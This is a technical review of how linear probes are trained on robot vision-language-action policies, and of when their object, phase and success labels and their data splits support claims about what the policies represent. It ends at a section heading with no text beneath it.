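# Object, phase and success probes in robot policies: when labels and data splits support the claims

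## What is a probe on a robot policy, and what is it used to claim?

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger neural network to test whether that activity predicts some property of the input. In robotics, the larger network is a policy, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The property usually concerns the task, such as which object the gripper holds, which phase of the job the robot has reached, or whether the attempt will succeed. Researchers don't change the policy while training the probe.

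Probing predates the robot policies it is now used to study. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method's use in language processing, Belinkov (2021) traces it to work from 2015 that trained classifiers to predict grammatical properties from word embeddings (the vectors a language model uses to represent words). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied it to image recognition. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, probe error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they measured.

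Probe scores rise with depth in that result because a linear classifier can extract the information more easily from later layers. Those layers cannot contain more information about the picture, since each one computes its output from the layer before it. A probe score therefore depends partly on the probe. Belinkov notes that it also depends on the data used to train and test the probe, the original model and that model's own training data, and that it is easy to credit the whole score to the model.

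### One episode through a policy

*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) labels, for example, an episode in which the robot has to pick up a black bowl that stands between a plate and a ramekin, and put it on the plate. The task comes from LIBERO-Spatial, one of the suites in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Spatial use the same objects but differ in where the target bowl stands.

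The policy is OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model and trained to output robot actions. At every frame, it splits the camera image and the instruction into tokens, which are image patches and word fragments, and represents each token as a vector. These vectors pass through 32 layers, each of which adds to them. OpenVLA's activations can be read at 33 places, counting the starting vectors, and each reading is a list of 4,096 numbers. For each frame, the model outputs seven numbers that specify a change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The simulator carries out the movement and the next frame begins.

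Many newer VLAs divide this work between two networks. MolmoBot, the main subject of *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), has a vision-language part and an action expert, each with 36 layers. The vision-language part receives the instruction and images from two cameras, one fixed and one on the wrist. The action expert receives proprioception (the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper) and 16 vectors of random noise. It refines the noise over ten passes into a chunk of 16 future actions, using a technique called flow matching. The robot executes eight of these actions before the policy processes new observations. Each layer of the action expert reads from the vision-language layer at the same depth, but the vision-language part receives nothing from the action expert. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes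 two other widely studied VLAs, Pi0.5 and GR00T N1, as also pairing a vision-language module with a separate action generator.

If a probe finds the gripper's position in MolmoBot's action expert, the result is unsurprising, because the action expert receives the joint readings as input. The same finding in the vision-language part is more interesting, because the network can only have computed the position there from pixels.

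MolmoBot runs in MolmoSpaces, a simulator of furnished houses where researchers can read the true state of every object and move objects during an episode. DROID, the other main data source in this report, is a collection of manipulation episodes recorded on real robots. The true object states are not available there, so labels have to come from what the robot measured.

### From recordings to a probe

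To build the probe's training data, researchers run the frozen policy on recorded or live episodes and save the activations. For one frame and one layer, this gives one vector per token, often hundreds. Researchers usually average these into a single vector z for the frame. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this with Pi0.5.

The choice of which tokens to average can change a probe's result. In MolmoBot's vision-language part, the target object's position within a scene becomes readable from the instruction tokens somewhere after layer 12, while the image patches carry little of that information at any layer. Someone who averaged only the image patches would have found almost nothing and might have concluded that the policy does not represent where its target is.

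To label each vector, Lu and colleagues wrote detector functions that read the simulator's state at every frame. In the bowl episode, the labels "bowl on table" and "should move towards bowl" are both 1 at the start. "Bowl grasped" changes to 1 when the fingers close, "bowl on table" changes to 0 as the bowl rises, and "bowl on plate" changes to 1 at the end. They paired the activation at each time step with the label from the same step, because a label from one step later would have trained the probe to predict the next step's state. They used five successful episodes for each of the ten tasks.

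The linear probe itself is one line:

ŷ = w · z + b

Here z is the activation vector, w is a learned weight vector of the same length, b is a learned constant and ŷ is the prediction. The common forms differ in how w and b are chosen.

For yes-or-no labels the usual choice is logistic regression, which passes the sum through a squashing function, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z+b)), and picks the weights that make the resulting probabilities fit the labels best. Lu and colleagues trained two such probes per layer, one for objects and one for actions, each of them predicting many yes-or-no labels at once. For a quantity such as distance or progress, ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

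Σ (y − w · z − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The penalty λ reduces overfitting, since 4,096 weights can fit a lot of noise. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses ridge probes to predict a number that is 0 throughout a failed episode and rises towards 1 as a successful one nears its end. Linear discriminant analysis, the third common form, works from class averages. For two classes with mean activations μ₀ and μ₁ and a shared within-class covariance Σ, it sets w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), the direction along which the class means are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. The MolmoBot experiments use it for contact and, in a four-class version, for phase.

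Linear probes are used because a more powerful probe, though it would often score higher, might memorise its training examples or compute the label itself from simpler features. Its score would then be weak evidence about the policy. (Belinkov reviews a test for this that uses scrambled labels.) "Decodable" therefore has a definite meaning only once someone has specified the class of probe, the data and the tolerated error. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* formally defines a concept as present, relative to a class of readouts and a tolerance ε, if the best readout in that class has an expected error of at most ε.

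### What the scores mean

Five measures account for most of the numbers in this literature.

| Measure | Definition | Small example | Score of an uninformed guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of frames that the probe labels correctly | 870 right out of 1,000 gives 0.87 | Share of the commonest class |
| Balanced accuracy | Accuracy within each class, then the average over classes | 90% right on "held" frames and 60% on "not held" gives 0.75 | 1 divided by the number of classes |
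| AUROC | Probability that a random positive frame scores higher than a random negative one | Positives score 0.9 and 0.6, negatives 0.7 and 0.2: three of four pairs are in order, which gives 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Precision-recall area | Average precision (share of flagged frames that are truly positive) as the threshold falls and recall (share of positives flagged) rises | In the same four frames, precision is 1 at the first positive and 2/3 at the second, which gives 0.83 | Share of positives |
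| R-squared | 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by that of always predicting the mean | True values 0, 0.5, 1 and predictions 0.1, 0.5, 0.9: 1 − 0.02/0.50 = 0.96 | 0 (a bad probe can go below) |

Plain accuracy is the metric that misleads most often. Suppose the bowl is on the table in 950 of 1,000 frames. A probe that ignores the activations and always answers "on the table" is right in 95% of frames, but its balanced accuracy is 50% and its AUROC is 0.5. Lu and colleagues knew of this problem and excluded every label that was true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of training frames. This filter is sensible but loose, since a label true in 98% of frames passes it. They report accuracies above 0.90 at most layers, which are hard to interpret without the base rate of each label. They also say that the objects and their positions varied too little across the ten tasks, which made the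 classification easy.

The contact probe on MolmoBot predicts whether the gripper is touching the target object. Its accuracy is 91.3%, while always guessing the same answer would achieve 65%, so the probe makes about a quarter as many errors. Its AUROC is 0.954, a measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold.

AUROC can be misleading when the label is rare. If the object slips in 10 out of 1,000 frames, and a probe flags nine of those 10 along with 5% of the other frames, its AUROC could be well above 0.9. But only nine of its roughly 59 alarms would be real, and an operator would soon ignore it. Unlike AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve reflects this low precision.

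R-squared depends on how much the label varies in the sample. A probe on MolmoBot predicts the target's position with an R-squared of 0.75 across houses, but part of that score comes from recognising the scene, because table heights differ between scenes. Subtracting each scene's average lowers the R-squared to 0.57.

### Four claims

A good score can support statements of very different reach. It helps to number them, in rising order of strength, with "the robot is holding the bowl" as the label:

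1. **The label is decodable in the sampled data.** Some linear probe separates the frames with a held bowl from the rest, in the episodes that the researchers collected.
2. **The label is decodable in new episodes, scenes or tasks.** The same probe, without retraining, still separates them in a kitchen or a task that was absent from its training data.
3. **The probe reads the named variable and not a correlate.** It responds to the holding itself, and not to closed fingers or to the fact that the episode is half over.
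4. **The policy uses it.** If someone changed this information inside the network, the robot would act differently.

Labels matter for all four claims, because a probe trained on wrong labels is evidence about something other than what it is named for. The split between training and test data matters mainly for claim 2. Claim 3 needs controls, which are comparisons designed to rule out a simpler explanation, and claim 4 needs interventions on the policy itself.

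The claims are ordered by how much evidence they need, but a later claim does not logically entail the earlier ones. A policy could act on a quantity that no linear probe recovers, which would make claim 4 true and claim 1 false for linear probes. In practice, people start from a decodable label and argue for the later claims, where the evidence tends to be weaker.

Zhang and colleagues are unusually careful to test the claims separately. For claim 2, their best probe on Pi0.5 reaches an R-squared of 0.74 on held-out trajectories from tasks the probe has seen, and 0.55 on tasks it has not seen. For claim 3, they compare only frames from the same task and the same time step, so neither task nor time step can explain the result. The Pi0.5 probes put about 92% of these pairs of frames in the right order.

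The gap below claim 4 can be even wider. Jiang and colleagues kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. Linear probes recovered the newly named object from the policies' activations with high accuracy, but the robots still mostly went for the original one. Across four policies in LIBERO's Object suite, they headed for it in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials.

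How fully a probe must satisfy these claims depends on what it is for. One use is monitoring a robot while it works. Bhardwaj and colleagues train a probe on Pi0.5 to estimate the fraction of the task that remains, and raise an alarm when the estimate lags too far behind the schedule of a normal successful run. Each estimate takes about 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 for Robometer, a four-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from video. In simulation, the probe separates failed from successful episodes with an AUROC of 0.909. A monitor like this must satisfy claim 2 under deployment conditions. It can probably still be useful if claim 3 partly fails, as long as whatever the probe is reading continues to correlate with task failure.

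Lu and colleagues have a more demanding kind of monitoring in mind. They pass the predicted labels to DIARC, a symbolic reasoning system, which could then detect a contradiction such as a bowl that is both on the plate and in the drawer. This requires each label to mean what its name suggests, so claim 3 must hold.

The other purpose is to understand how the policy works, which requires claim 4. A separate paper, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), reports that a single linear probe reads task progress from Pi0.5 and also works on unseen tasks, but provides no meaningful way to steer the robot. This doesn't make the probe less useful as a monitor, but the probe does not show whether Pi0.5 uses the estimate of progress to choose its actions.

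## Where do object labels come from, and when can they be trusted?

A simulator stores the exact position and orientation of every object, but these numbers do not include relations such as whether a bowl is on a plate. OmniGibson's *Object States*, a documentation page for a household simulator, explains that the raw poses of objects and joints do not capture relations such as OnTop and Inside. Somebody has to write a rule that turns the numbers into a yes or a no. Researchers can also take object labels from the words of the instruction, from camera images or from the robot's own movements, and each of these sources leads to different errors.

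### Rules that turn positions into relations

LIBERO uses such rules to decide whether a robot has completed its task. RoboVerse, a simulation platform, reimplements the rules to run without LIBERO's code, documents them and reports no disagreement with the originals on any of the 130 tasks. The rules test "on" in three different ways. One object is on another if it is above the other object, touches it and lines up with it horizontally. If the instruction refers to a region of a fixture, the object must be over that region and touch the fixture. For a region of the table, there is no contact test. "Open" and "closed" have separate thresholds, and a drawer between them is neither.

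Another simulator, iGibson, uses different thresholds. In its *Extended States and Logic States*, a drawer counts as open once it has moved more than 5% of its range, which is 1.5 cm for a drawer that slides 30 cm. Two objects count as next to each other if the gap between them is below a threshold that grows with their average size. A probe for "open" trained on one simulator's labels and tested on the other's could lose accuracy even if the policy had not changed.

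Errors from such rules cluster near the thresholds. A bowl that bounces as it lands may be on the plate, off it and on it again within a few frames. "Left of" has a different problem because it depends on the viewpoint. The robot's left is on the right for a camera that faces the robot. Labels based on either viewpoint are consistent while the camera stays fixed, but once it moves, a label computed from the robot's base no longer matches what "left" means in the image.

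"Grasped" is even harder to define. The MolmoBot experiments in *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* label contact instead, which is true when any part of the gripper touches the object with nonzero force. This definition is clear, but it also counts a gripper that merely brushes against a cup. The label may also need to specify which parts count as the object. *SlotVLA* (2025), which adds object labels to LIBERO, notes that the simulator often builds one object from several separate parts, such as meshes and handles. A contact rule that checked only the body of a mug would miss a gripper holding it by the handle.

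A correct labeling rule can also produce wrong labels if the labels and activations come from different runs. For the contact probe, the MolmoBot researchers needed activations that they had not saved, so they reran the policy on 299 episodes with the same houses and random seeds. In 259 of the new runs, the simulator chose a different target object. Low-precision arithmetic also made repeated runs differ. The researchers therefore took every label from the new runs. If they had reused the old labels, about 87% of the episodes would have had labels for the wrong object, and checking the contact rule would not have revealed the error.

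### Labels from words, images and movements

The easiest source of object labels is the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) picks out object names with a fixed text rule. In most cases, a name starts after "the" and runs to the next function word. In the LIBERO-Spatial instruction about the black bowl between a plate and a ramekin, a rule like this finds all three names but does not distinguish the object to be moved from the landmarks that locate it. The scene also contains two black bowls, so the name alone does not identify the target. And because the policy receives the instruction as input, a probe may recover the name from those words alone.

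Human annotators can use "on" and "grasped" in their ordinary sense, without tuning a threshold. But they will probably disagree about borderline frames and mark some changes a little early or late.

An object detector or a vision-language model can label far more frames than people can. But its mistakes are a bigger problem for probing, because it processes the same kind of images as the policy and may make the same mistakes. For example, the policy in *Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) encodes images with two pretrained vision networks, SigLIP and DINOv2. If the labelling model also used one of these, both models might mistake a ramekin for a bowl, and the probe would score highly by reproducing that mistake. Checking a sample of the labels by hand is the obvious way to catch such mistakes.

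On real robots, researchers often fall back on what the arm did. In the DROID recordings nobody measured where the objects were, so *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* replaces "distance to the target" with distance to the eventual grasp location. This is the gripper's own position at the first moment its fingers start to close, ignoring small twitches. The proxy is reasonable but it has several faults:

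- It is zero at the moment of closing by construction, even if the fingers close on air.
- If someone grips a mug by the handle, the label is off by the distance from the handle to the mug's centre.
- If the gripper nudges the object before grasping it, all the earlier labels refer to a place where the object was not yet standing.

The researchers used only pick-and-place episodes with a single grasp and release. This excludes most failed attempts, which makes the proxy more accurate but also leaves out the cases where the grasp location and the object's location would differ most. Human operators steered the robots in DROID, and the policies only processed the recorded images afterwards, so the label describes where the operator was heading, which may not be where the policy would have gone.

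*Seeing Is Not Reaching* applies a similar idea to policies that do control the arm. It takes the first step at which the gripper command changes from open to closed and credits the object or fixture nearest the gripper. Something is always nearest, so the rule would credit something even if the gripper closed in mid-air. The researchers checked 30,147 cases in which the rule credited the requested object. The median distance from the gripper to the nearest part of that object was about 2 cm, and it exceeded 15 cm in only 71 cases. These distances support the labels that credit the requested object, but the check does not cover cases in which the rule credited something else.

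### Three meanings of "the object"

An object label can refer to what is in the scene, what the instruction names, or what the robot moves toward. These agree in an ordinary successful demonstration, where the instruction names the bowl, the bowl is there, and the arm goes to it. A probe trained on such data would get the same score whichever of the three it decoded.

The requested object and the object a policy reaches for can differ when someone changes the instruction without changing the scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports 1,000 such episodes from six VLAs, and the gripper first closed on the newly requested object in two of them. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, went to the location from the scene's original task every time. Pi0 mostly went to the spot where the requested object had stood during training, although another object now stood there. In these episodes, the correct label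 for a "target" probe depends on whether "target" means the requested object or the one the policy reaches for.

The Pi0 case also exposes a weakness in labels based on movement. The nearest-object rule would pick whatever object now stands in the old spot, but the robot was probably heading for the place and not the object, so the researchers recorded places as well as objects. In two tasks, the moved object happened to land in another task's usual spot, and a robot that reached it there might have been following habit. Pi0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes if these cases are counted and in 28 if they are excluded, so a third of the apparent successes depended on this labelling decision.

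A probe's result can also depend on which objects its labels cover. On MolmoBot, researchers trained one probe to read the table positions of all visible objects and another to read only the position of the object named in the instruction. Only the second probe could follow the target as it moved within a scene, at least for the fixed camera. Other objects were still detectable in the individual image patches where they appeared, but the named object was the only one whose position a probe could read from outside the object's own patch. "MolmoBot represents where objects are" would therefore be too broad a summary.

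### Hidden objects

The simulator's record includes objects that no camera shows, such as a bowl behind the robot's arm or inside a closed drawer. The record gives the bowl's location correctly, but the policy may have had no way to work out that location from its input.

The only image OpenVLA receives is the current one, so if the bowl is hidden in it, the network has no visual evidence of the bowl's position. MolmoBot also receives a frame from eight steps earlier, so it could still use the position of an object that was visible then. A probe that locates objects hidden for more than eight steps has most likely learned where they usually are, or uses location information from the instruction. One LIBERO-Spatial instruction, for example, refers to "the black bowl in the top drawer of the wooden cabinet".

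Camera-based labels have the opposite problem. A detector may label a bowl as absent when the robot's arm hides it, and a probe that correctly tracked the bowl would then be marked wrong.

It helps to label visibility separately and to score the frames where the object is hidden on their own. iGibson counts an object as in view if at least one pixel of the robot's image shows its surface. One pixel is rarely enough to recognise anything, so a higher threshold would be more useful. The LIBERO-Probing benchmark from *Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models* offers a starting point, because it re-renders LIBERO's training scenes to obtain the true depth and a semantic mask, which assigns each pixel to a category. With a separate mask for each object, it would be simple to count the object's visible pixels.

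### The OpenVLA experiment in full

Lu and colleagues used labels from a simulator, so they avoided most of the errors above, and they split training and test data by whole episodes. Their result is still weak, for reasons mostly unrelated to label accuracy.

One study tested whether OpenVLA's activations contain the kind of facts that a symbolic reasoning system uses. The hypothesis was that object facts would be readable in the early layers and action facts in the later ones. The object facts used seven relations (behind, in front of, inside, left of, right of, on, on the table) and two properties (open, turned on). Applying these to particular objects gave 224 atoms, or single yes-or-no statements such as "bowl 1 is on plate 1". The action facts used "grasped" and "should move towards" and gave 12 atoms. The study used two probes at each of the 33 layers, for a total of 66.

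The researchers ran OpenVLA until it had succeeded five times on each of the ten tasks, which gave 50 episodes. The labels from their detector functions can overlap. In the last frame of the published example, the bowl is labeled as both on the plate and still grasped. They did not balance the classes because they reasoned that their filter for near-constant labels, with limits of 1% and 99%, had already removed the worst imbalance.

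The filter removed "turned on" entirely, because the stove was never switched on, and it also removed "on the table". The paper explains that the atoms for these two never changed, but this seems to conflict with its own example, in which "bowl 1 is on the table" changes from true to false as the robot lifts the bowl.

Accuracy was above 0.90 for both kinds of fact and was clearly lower only at layer 0, the starting vectors. The expected difference between early and late layers did not appear.

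The reported accuracies are averages over all the atoms of a relation, which can hide a failure. If "on" had 20 atoms, and 19 of them were each true in 2% of frames, a probe that always predicted "false" for those 19 would be 98% accurate on each. It could then score 60% on the one atom that mattered, the bowl on the plate, and still average 96%.

A larger problem is that most of the atoms hardly varied within a task. Lu and colleagues point out that all objects except the two black bowls had the same placements in all ten tasks. Most relations between objects were therefore the same in every task. A relation involving a bowl could differ between tasks, but it stayed the same throughout an episode unless the robot moved that bowl.

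The 1% filter does not catch labels of this kind because it uses the frequency over all tasks together. A label that is always true in five tasks and always false in the other five therefore appears balanced. The table below shows this with invented numbers for four of the tasks and 100 frames from each. The "lookup" ignores the activations and gives the most common answer for the task each frame comes from.

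| Task: pick up the black bowl... | "Other bowl is left of the plate": true frames | Lookup correct | "Target bowl is grasped": true frames | Lookup correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between the plate and the ramekin | 100 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| next to the ramekin | 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| on the stove | 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| on the cookie box | 100 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| All 400 frames | 200 | 400 (100%) | 160 | 240 (60%) |

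The lookup correctly predicts the other bowl's position in every frame, and balanced accuracy would not expose it because the label is true in exactly half of the frames. For "grasped", the lookup does no better than always predicting "no".

Even with an episode split, a probe can predict the first label just by recognising the task, because the test episodes come from the same tasks as the training episodes. The task is easy to recognise because OpenVLA receives the instruction in every frame. In LIBERO-Spatial, the instruction also states where the target bowl starts, so a probe that decodes "bowl 1 is on the stove" in the opening frames may be detecting only the words "on the stove" in the instruction.

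Some atoms did change during an episode, including "grasped", "bowl 1 is on plate 1", and "should move towards" for the bowl and for the plate. Task identity alone cannot predict when these change. But the destination was always the plate, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, so "should move towards the plate" was true whenever the robot had picked up the bowl and not yet put it down. Although this atom has an object in its name, in this data it marks a stage of the task, and a probe could predict it perfectly without any information about plates.

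Keeping only the successful episodes narrowed the data further. In a successful episode, the robot moves towards the object it was told to move towards, so the label cannot distinguish the instruction from the behaviour. Successful episodes also contain few frames in which the fingers have closed on nothing or on the wrong bowl. Those frames would show whether a probe for "grasped" responds to the grasp or only to the closed fingers.

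Lu and colleagues suspect that the fixed placements and single destination hid the difference between layers they were looking for. They call for tasks with varied objects, layouts and goals. So the experiment supports very little beyond the claim that these labels can be decoded in the sampled data.

### What has to vary

An object label is useful for testing a probe only if it takes both values within at least one task. Researchers can check this before training any probe by computing how often each label is true in each task and discarding labels that don't vary within any task. They can run the lookup from the table nearly as quickly, and if it scores 95%, a probe that scores 96% adds almost nothing.

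More precise labels do not help if the situations stay the same. LIBERO-Probing has exact depth and masks for every frame, but they come from the same demonstration states the policy was trained on. If a plate never moves in those demonstrations, its position label is constant, however precise it is.

The scene layout and the instruction must also vary independently of each other. *SlotVLA* reports that LIBERO-Goal uses one object layout for all ten of its tasks, while LIBERO-Spatial uses ten layouts for its ten tasks. Because LIBERO-Goal pairs different instructions with the same layout, it can test whether the object named in the instruction can be decoded, though a probe may be relying on the instruction's wording alone. It can't test whether the objects' starting positions can be decoded. In LIBERO-Spatial, the layout changes with every instruction, so either could explain a probe's score.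 Separating them would require a dataset with several instructions for each layout and several layouts for each instruction.

To test whether a probe reads an object's position, the arm's position has to vary independently of the object's. In normal episodes the gripper travels to the target, so by the end either position predicts the other. The MolmoBot researchers broke this link by teleporting both the object and the arm. In each of 945 scenes, they combined five object placements with ten arm poses and dropped the combinations in which the two were less than 12 cm apart. In the resulting data, the gripper's true horizontal position predicted the object's with an R-squared of at most 0.02, and vice versa, so a probe that finds the object cannot be doing so by finding the gripper.

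Labels for what the robot is holding or approaching require failed episodes, such as ones where the gripper closes beside the bowl, picks up the other bowl, or drops the bowl halfway. These are easy to collect in a simulator. Lu and colleagues must have discarded any failures that OpenVLA produced while they were collecting five successes per task.

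## How are the phases of a manipulation task labelled?

Phases such as "grasping" and "transporting" are stretches of a whole trajectory that people have named, so someone has to decide how many there are and where each one begins. A simulator can detect from a single frame whether the gripper touches a bowl, but the phase cannot be determined that way.

The number of phases varies widely between studies. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) divides manipulation into two phases, before and after contact. *TAMS* (2026), a system for streaming video from remotely operated robots, uses six: reach, align, grasp, transport, pre-release and release. The MolmoBot experiments use four. None of these divisions is wrong, but the claim that a policy represents phase means little unless it specifies which phases.

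### Two rules in one paper

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses one rule to label phases in simulated episodes and another for DROID. In simulation, reach ends and grasp begins four steps before the first command to close the gripper. Grasp lasts until the object has risen 3 mm after the gripper's final close. Transport follows, ending when the object starts its last uninterrupted descent of at least 1 cm before release, or at release if there is no such descent. Place covers the rest of the episode.

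DROID does not record object heights, so its rule uses only the measured gripper position. Reach lasts until the fingers start to close, grasp until they get to 90% of the position at which they hold the object, and transport for as long as they stay there. Place covers the next six queries to the policy, or 3.2 seconds, and the researchers do not score anything later. A query comes about every half-second, so a quick grasp may supply only one or two labelled points.

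The table applies both rules to an invented episode of 120 frames. The first closing command comes at frame 55, and the fingers start to move at 56 and reach the 90% mark at 59. The object has risen 3 mm by frame 61, starts its final descent at 91, and leaves the opening fingers at 109.

| Phase | Simulator rule | DROID rule | Frames with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1–50 | 1–55 | 50 |
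| Grasp | 51–60 | 56–58 | 3 |
| Transport | 61–90 | 59–108 | 30 |
| Place | 91–120 | 109–120 | 12 |

The rules agree on 95 of the 120 frames, or 79%. In most of the other 25, the robot is lowering the object, which is "place" under the simulator rule and "transport" under the DROID rule. A probe that followed the simulator rule perfectly would therefore be wrong on about a fifth of the frames under the DROID rule, even if it had correctly identified what the robot was doing. The researchers applied the two rules to different data, so their results do not show how often the rules would agree on real episodes. They found the four phases decodable in both settings, but the definitions of the phases differed slightly between the two.

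The simulator rule also depends on information from later in the episode. When the fingers close, neither an observer nor the policy can determine whether this is the final close. This makes no difference if the first attempt succeeds, but it causes problems when the robot has to try again.

### Labels from scripts, people and software

A script that controls the robot can record each phase as it begins. Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) released 5,000 scripted demonstrations of kitchen tasks in *RoboQuest*. Every control step belongs to exactly one subtask, such as trying to pull a knob, and each subtask is part of a longer stage. Subtasks last about 10 seconds, or 200 control steps, and stages last 10 to 50 seconds. An episode has 20 subtasks on average, ranging from 10 for opening a puzzle box to 42 for finding the odd parcel with a balance. The boundaries presumably mark exactly when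 the script moves to its next instruction, but the arm's movement may visibly change slightly later.

Human annotators usually watch the video and mark where each subtask starts and ends, as they do in *I3L* (2026), a study of mobile robots. One person can mark a sharp event very consistently. In *RoboInF* (2026), an annotator marked 24 contact events on robot video twice, at least a day apart, and the two marks differed by 0.052 seconds on average, or about one frame at 20 frames per second. However, contact is an easy case, and this result doesn't measure agreement between different annotators.

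People agree less on subtasks. *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots* (2022) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.82 for segment timing and a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.72 for subtask names. The correlation compares the annotators' differences with the overall spread of the timings, so it does not show how many frames apart the annotators were.

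*Trespassing the Boundaries* (Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues, 2017) measured how closely annotators agree on when an action begins and ends. The study used video from cameras worn by people handling objects, and scored pairs of annotators by intersection over union, which is the time both marked divided by the time at least one of them marked. Annotators who knew only the name of the action averaged 0.63, while others who followed an explicit definition of its start and end averaged 0.83. If two people each mark a ten-frame grasp, but one starts and ends two frames later, they share eight frames out of twelve and score 0.67. Without a written definition, one should therefore expect a disagreement of roughly two frames on a grasp that short. Existing datasets were also inconsistent about where actions begin. One "open door" segment included the hand's approach to the door, while another began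 with the hand already on the handle.

Some projects accept much less agreement between annotators. In *HD-EPIC* (2025), a dataset of kitchen video, at least three people mark each action, and their agreement must be at least 0.3. Two ten-frame intervals would meet that threshold even if one started five frames after the other.

The most detailed figures on annotator agreement come from surgery, where researchers have trained networks to recognise the phase of an operation from video. In *Proposal and multicentric validation of a laparoscopic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass surgery ontology* (Lavanchy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), two experienced surgeons annotated the same 20 operations with 12 phases and 46 finer steps. Kappa was 95.9% for phases and 80.8% for steps, and the surgeons' boundaries differed by an average of 9.1 seconds for phases and 12.4 seconds for steps. When one surgeon annotated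 ten videos again after a month, the phase boundaries still moved by 7.8 seconds.

The 95.9% can't be assumed to hold for robots. A phase in these operations lasts around ten minutes, so nine seconds hardly affect the score, but a robot's grasp may take less than a second. The drop from phases to steps is more useful, since it suggests that agreement gets worse as segments get shorter.

How researchers check their labels also matters. For the *Heidelberg colorectal data set for surgical data science*, five surgeons named the phase at ten random moments in each of 30 operations. Random moments seldom fall near a boundary, so this mostly tests whether the surgeons understood the phases in the same way. *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy* used two annotators for every video and dropped 77 of the 448 videos, those on which the annotators agreed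 for fewer than 80% of frames. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the dropped videos, which a supplement analyses separately, are probably of operations that did not follow the usual course. A probing study would do better to have two people label a sample of frames near phase boundaries, and to report the disagreements without removing them.

Software can segment far more episodes than people can. *SPARC* (2026) finds the intervals in which the gripper is closed and combines them with the parsed instruction. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) uses camera images and changes in the robot's actions and state to propose boundaries, then refines them and checks their order. In *SuperSuit* (2026), people verify and correct the boundaries a model proposes.

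Automatic rules can make phase labels depend partly on variables unrelated to the task, such as episode length. The five-stage rule in *Spatially Prompted Visual Trajectory Prediction for Egocentric Manipulation* (2026) uses gripper width and movement, but it also starts "pre-grasp" about 10% of an episode before the grasp and leaves 5% of an episode between the fingers closing and the start of "transport". The researchers inspected 15 episodes by hand and found no phases out of order, but the rule enforces the order, so the inspection was almost certain to find none.

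### When the network receives what the label is made from

The DROID phase labels are a function of the gripper's position over time. A probe that predicts them from a layer that receives this position may therefore only be recovering the labelling rule.

A simple lookup could label the phase from the current gripper reading alone: "reach" if the fingers are fully open, "grasp" if they are partly closed and "transport" if they are in the holding position. If all objects were equally wide, this lookup would get every reach, grasp and transport frame right and every place frame wrong, because the fingers are also opening or open during placing. Its balanced accuracy would be 75%, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding anything that separates the beginning of an episode from the end, such as the arm's position, would correct most of the remaining errors. The DROID phase probes read the action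 experts of two VLAs, Pi0.5 and MolmoAct2. Pi0.5 takes proprioception as input, at least in the version that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned, so a phase score from its action expert is hard to interpret without this lookup's score for comparison.

The simulator rule is less exposed to this problem, because the robot's joint readings don't include the object's height. But it is circular in another way, because the label depends on the policy's own output. The label changes from reach to grasp four steps before the first closing command, and MolmoBot plans 16 actions at a time. If the policy processes new images within those four steps, the chunk that the action expert is computing already includes the closing command. A probe on the action expert could then get the boundary right by detecting the planned command, even if the network doesn't represent phase.

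MolmoBot's vision-language part avoids both problems, since it receives no joint readings and nothing from the action expert. Balanced accuracy was 0.92 in the action expert, 0.86 on the image tokens of the vision-language part and 0.87 on its other tokens. The two vision-language scores are lower, but they are better evidence that the network infers the phase from the images. However, it may be detecting little more than closed fingers, and the decoded phase shifts when the researchers show the policy the same frame twice.

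Vision-language layers are not always safe, however. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) compares ways of feeding joint readings into a VLA and finds that the current reading works best when fed into the vision-language side. In a model built that way, those layers also receive the gripper's position. OpenVLA takes only an image and an instruction, so none of its layers receive the gripper's position, but its last layers compute the next gripper command.

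The same study ran each model twice on 180 matched situations, with the same image, instruction and noise, once with the joint readings and once without. Someone probing for phase could score the probe on both sets of activations to test whether it relies on those readings. If accuracy falls sharply without them, it does. A small drop is harder to interpret, since the policy may behave oddly when an input it expects is missing.

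Some policies use phase labels by design. *Long-VLA* (2025) gives the policy a number that is −1 while the arm moves towards the object and 1 while it interacts with it, and changes which camera the network can attend to in each phase. A phase probe on this model would therefore succeed trivially. Liu and colleagues trained Pi0.5 to predict the current subtask as well as the actions, so a probe that finds the subtask there shows that the training worked. This is a much weaker result than finding the subtask in a policy trained without such labels.

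Researchers can also label phases without reference to the gripper, by using the object's movement or having people annotate the video. The gripper's position may still help the probe, because the fingers close during a grasp, but the label's definition no longer guarantees a high score.

### Scoring near the boundaries

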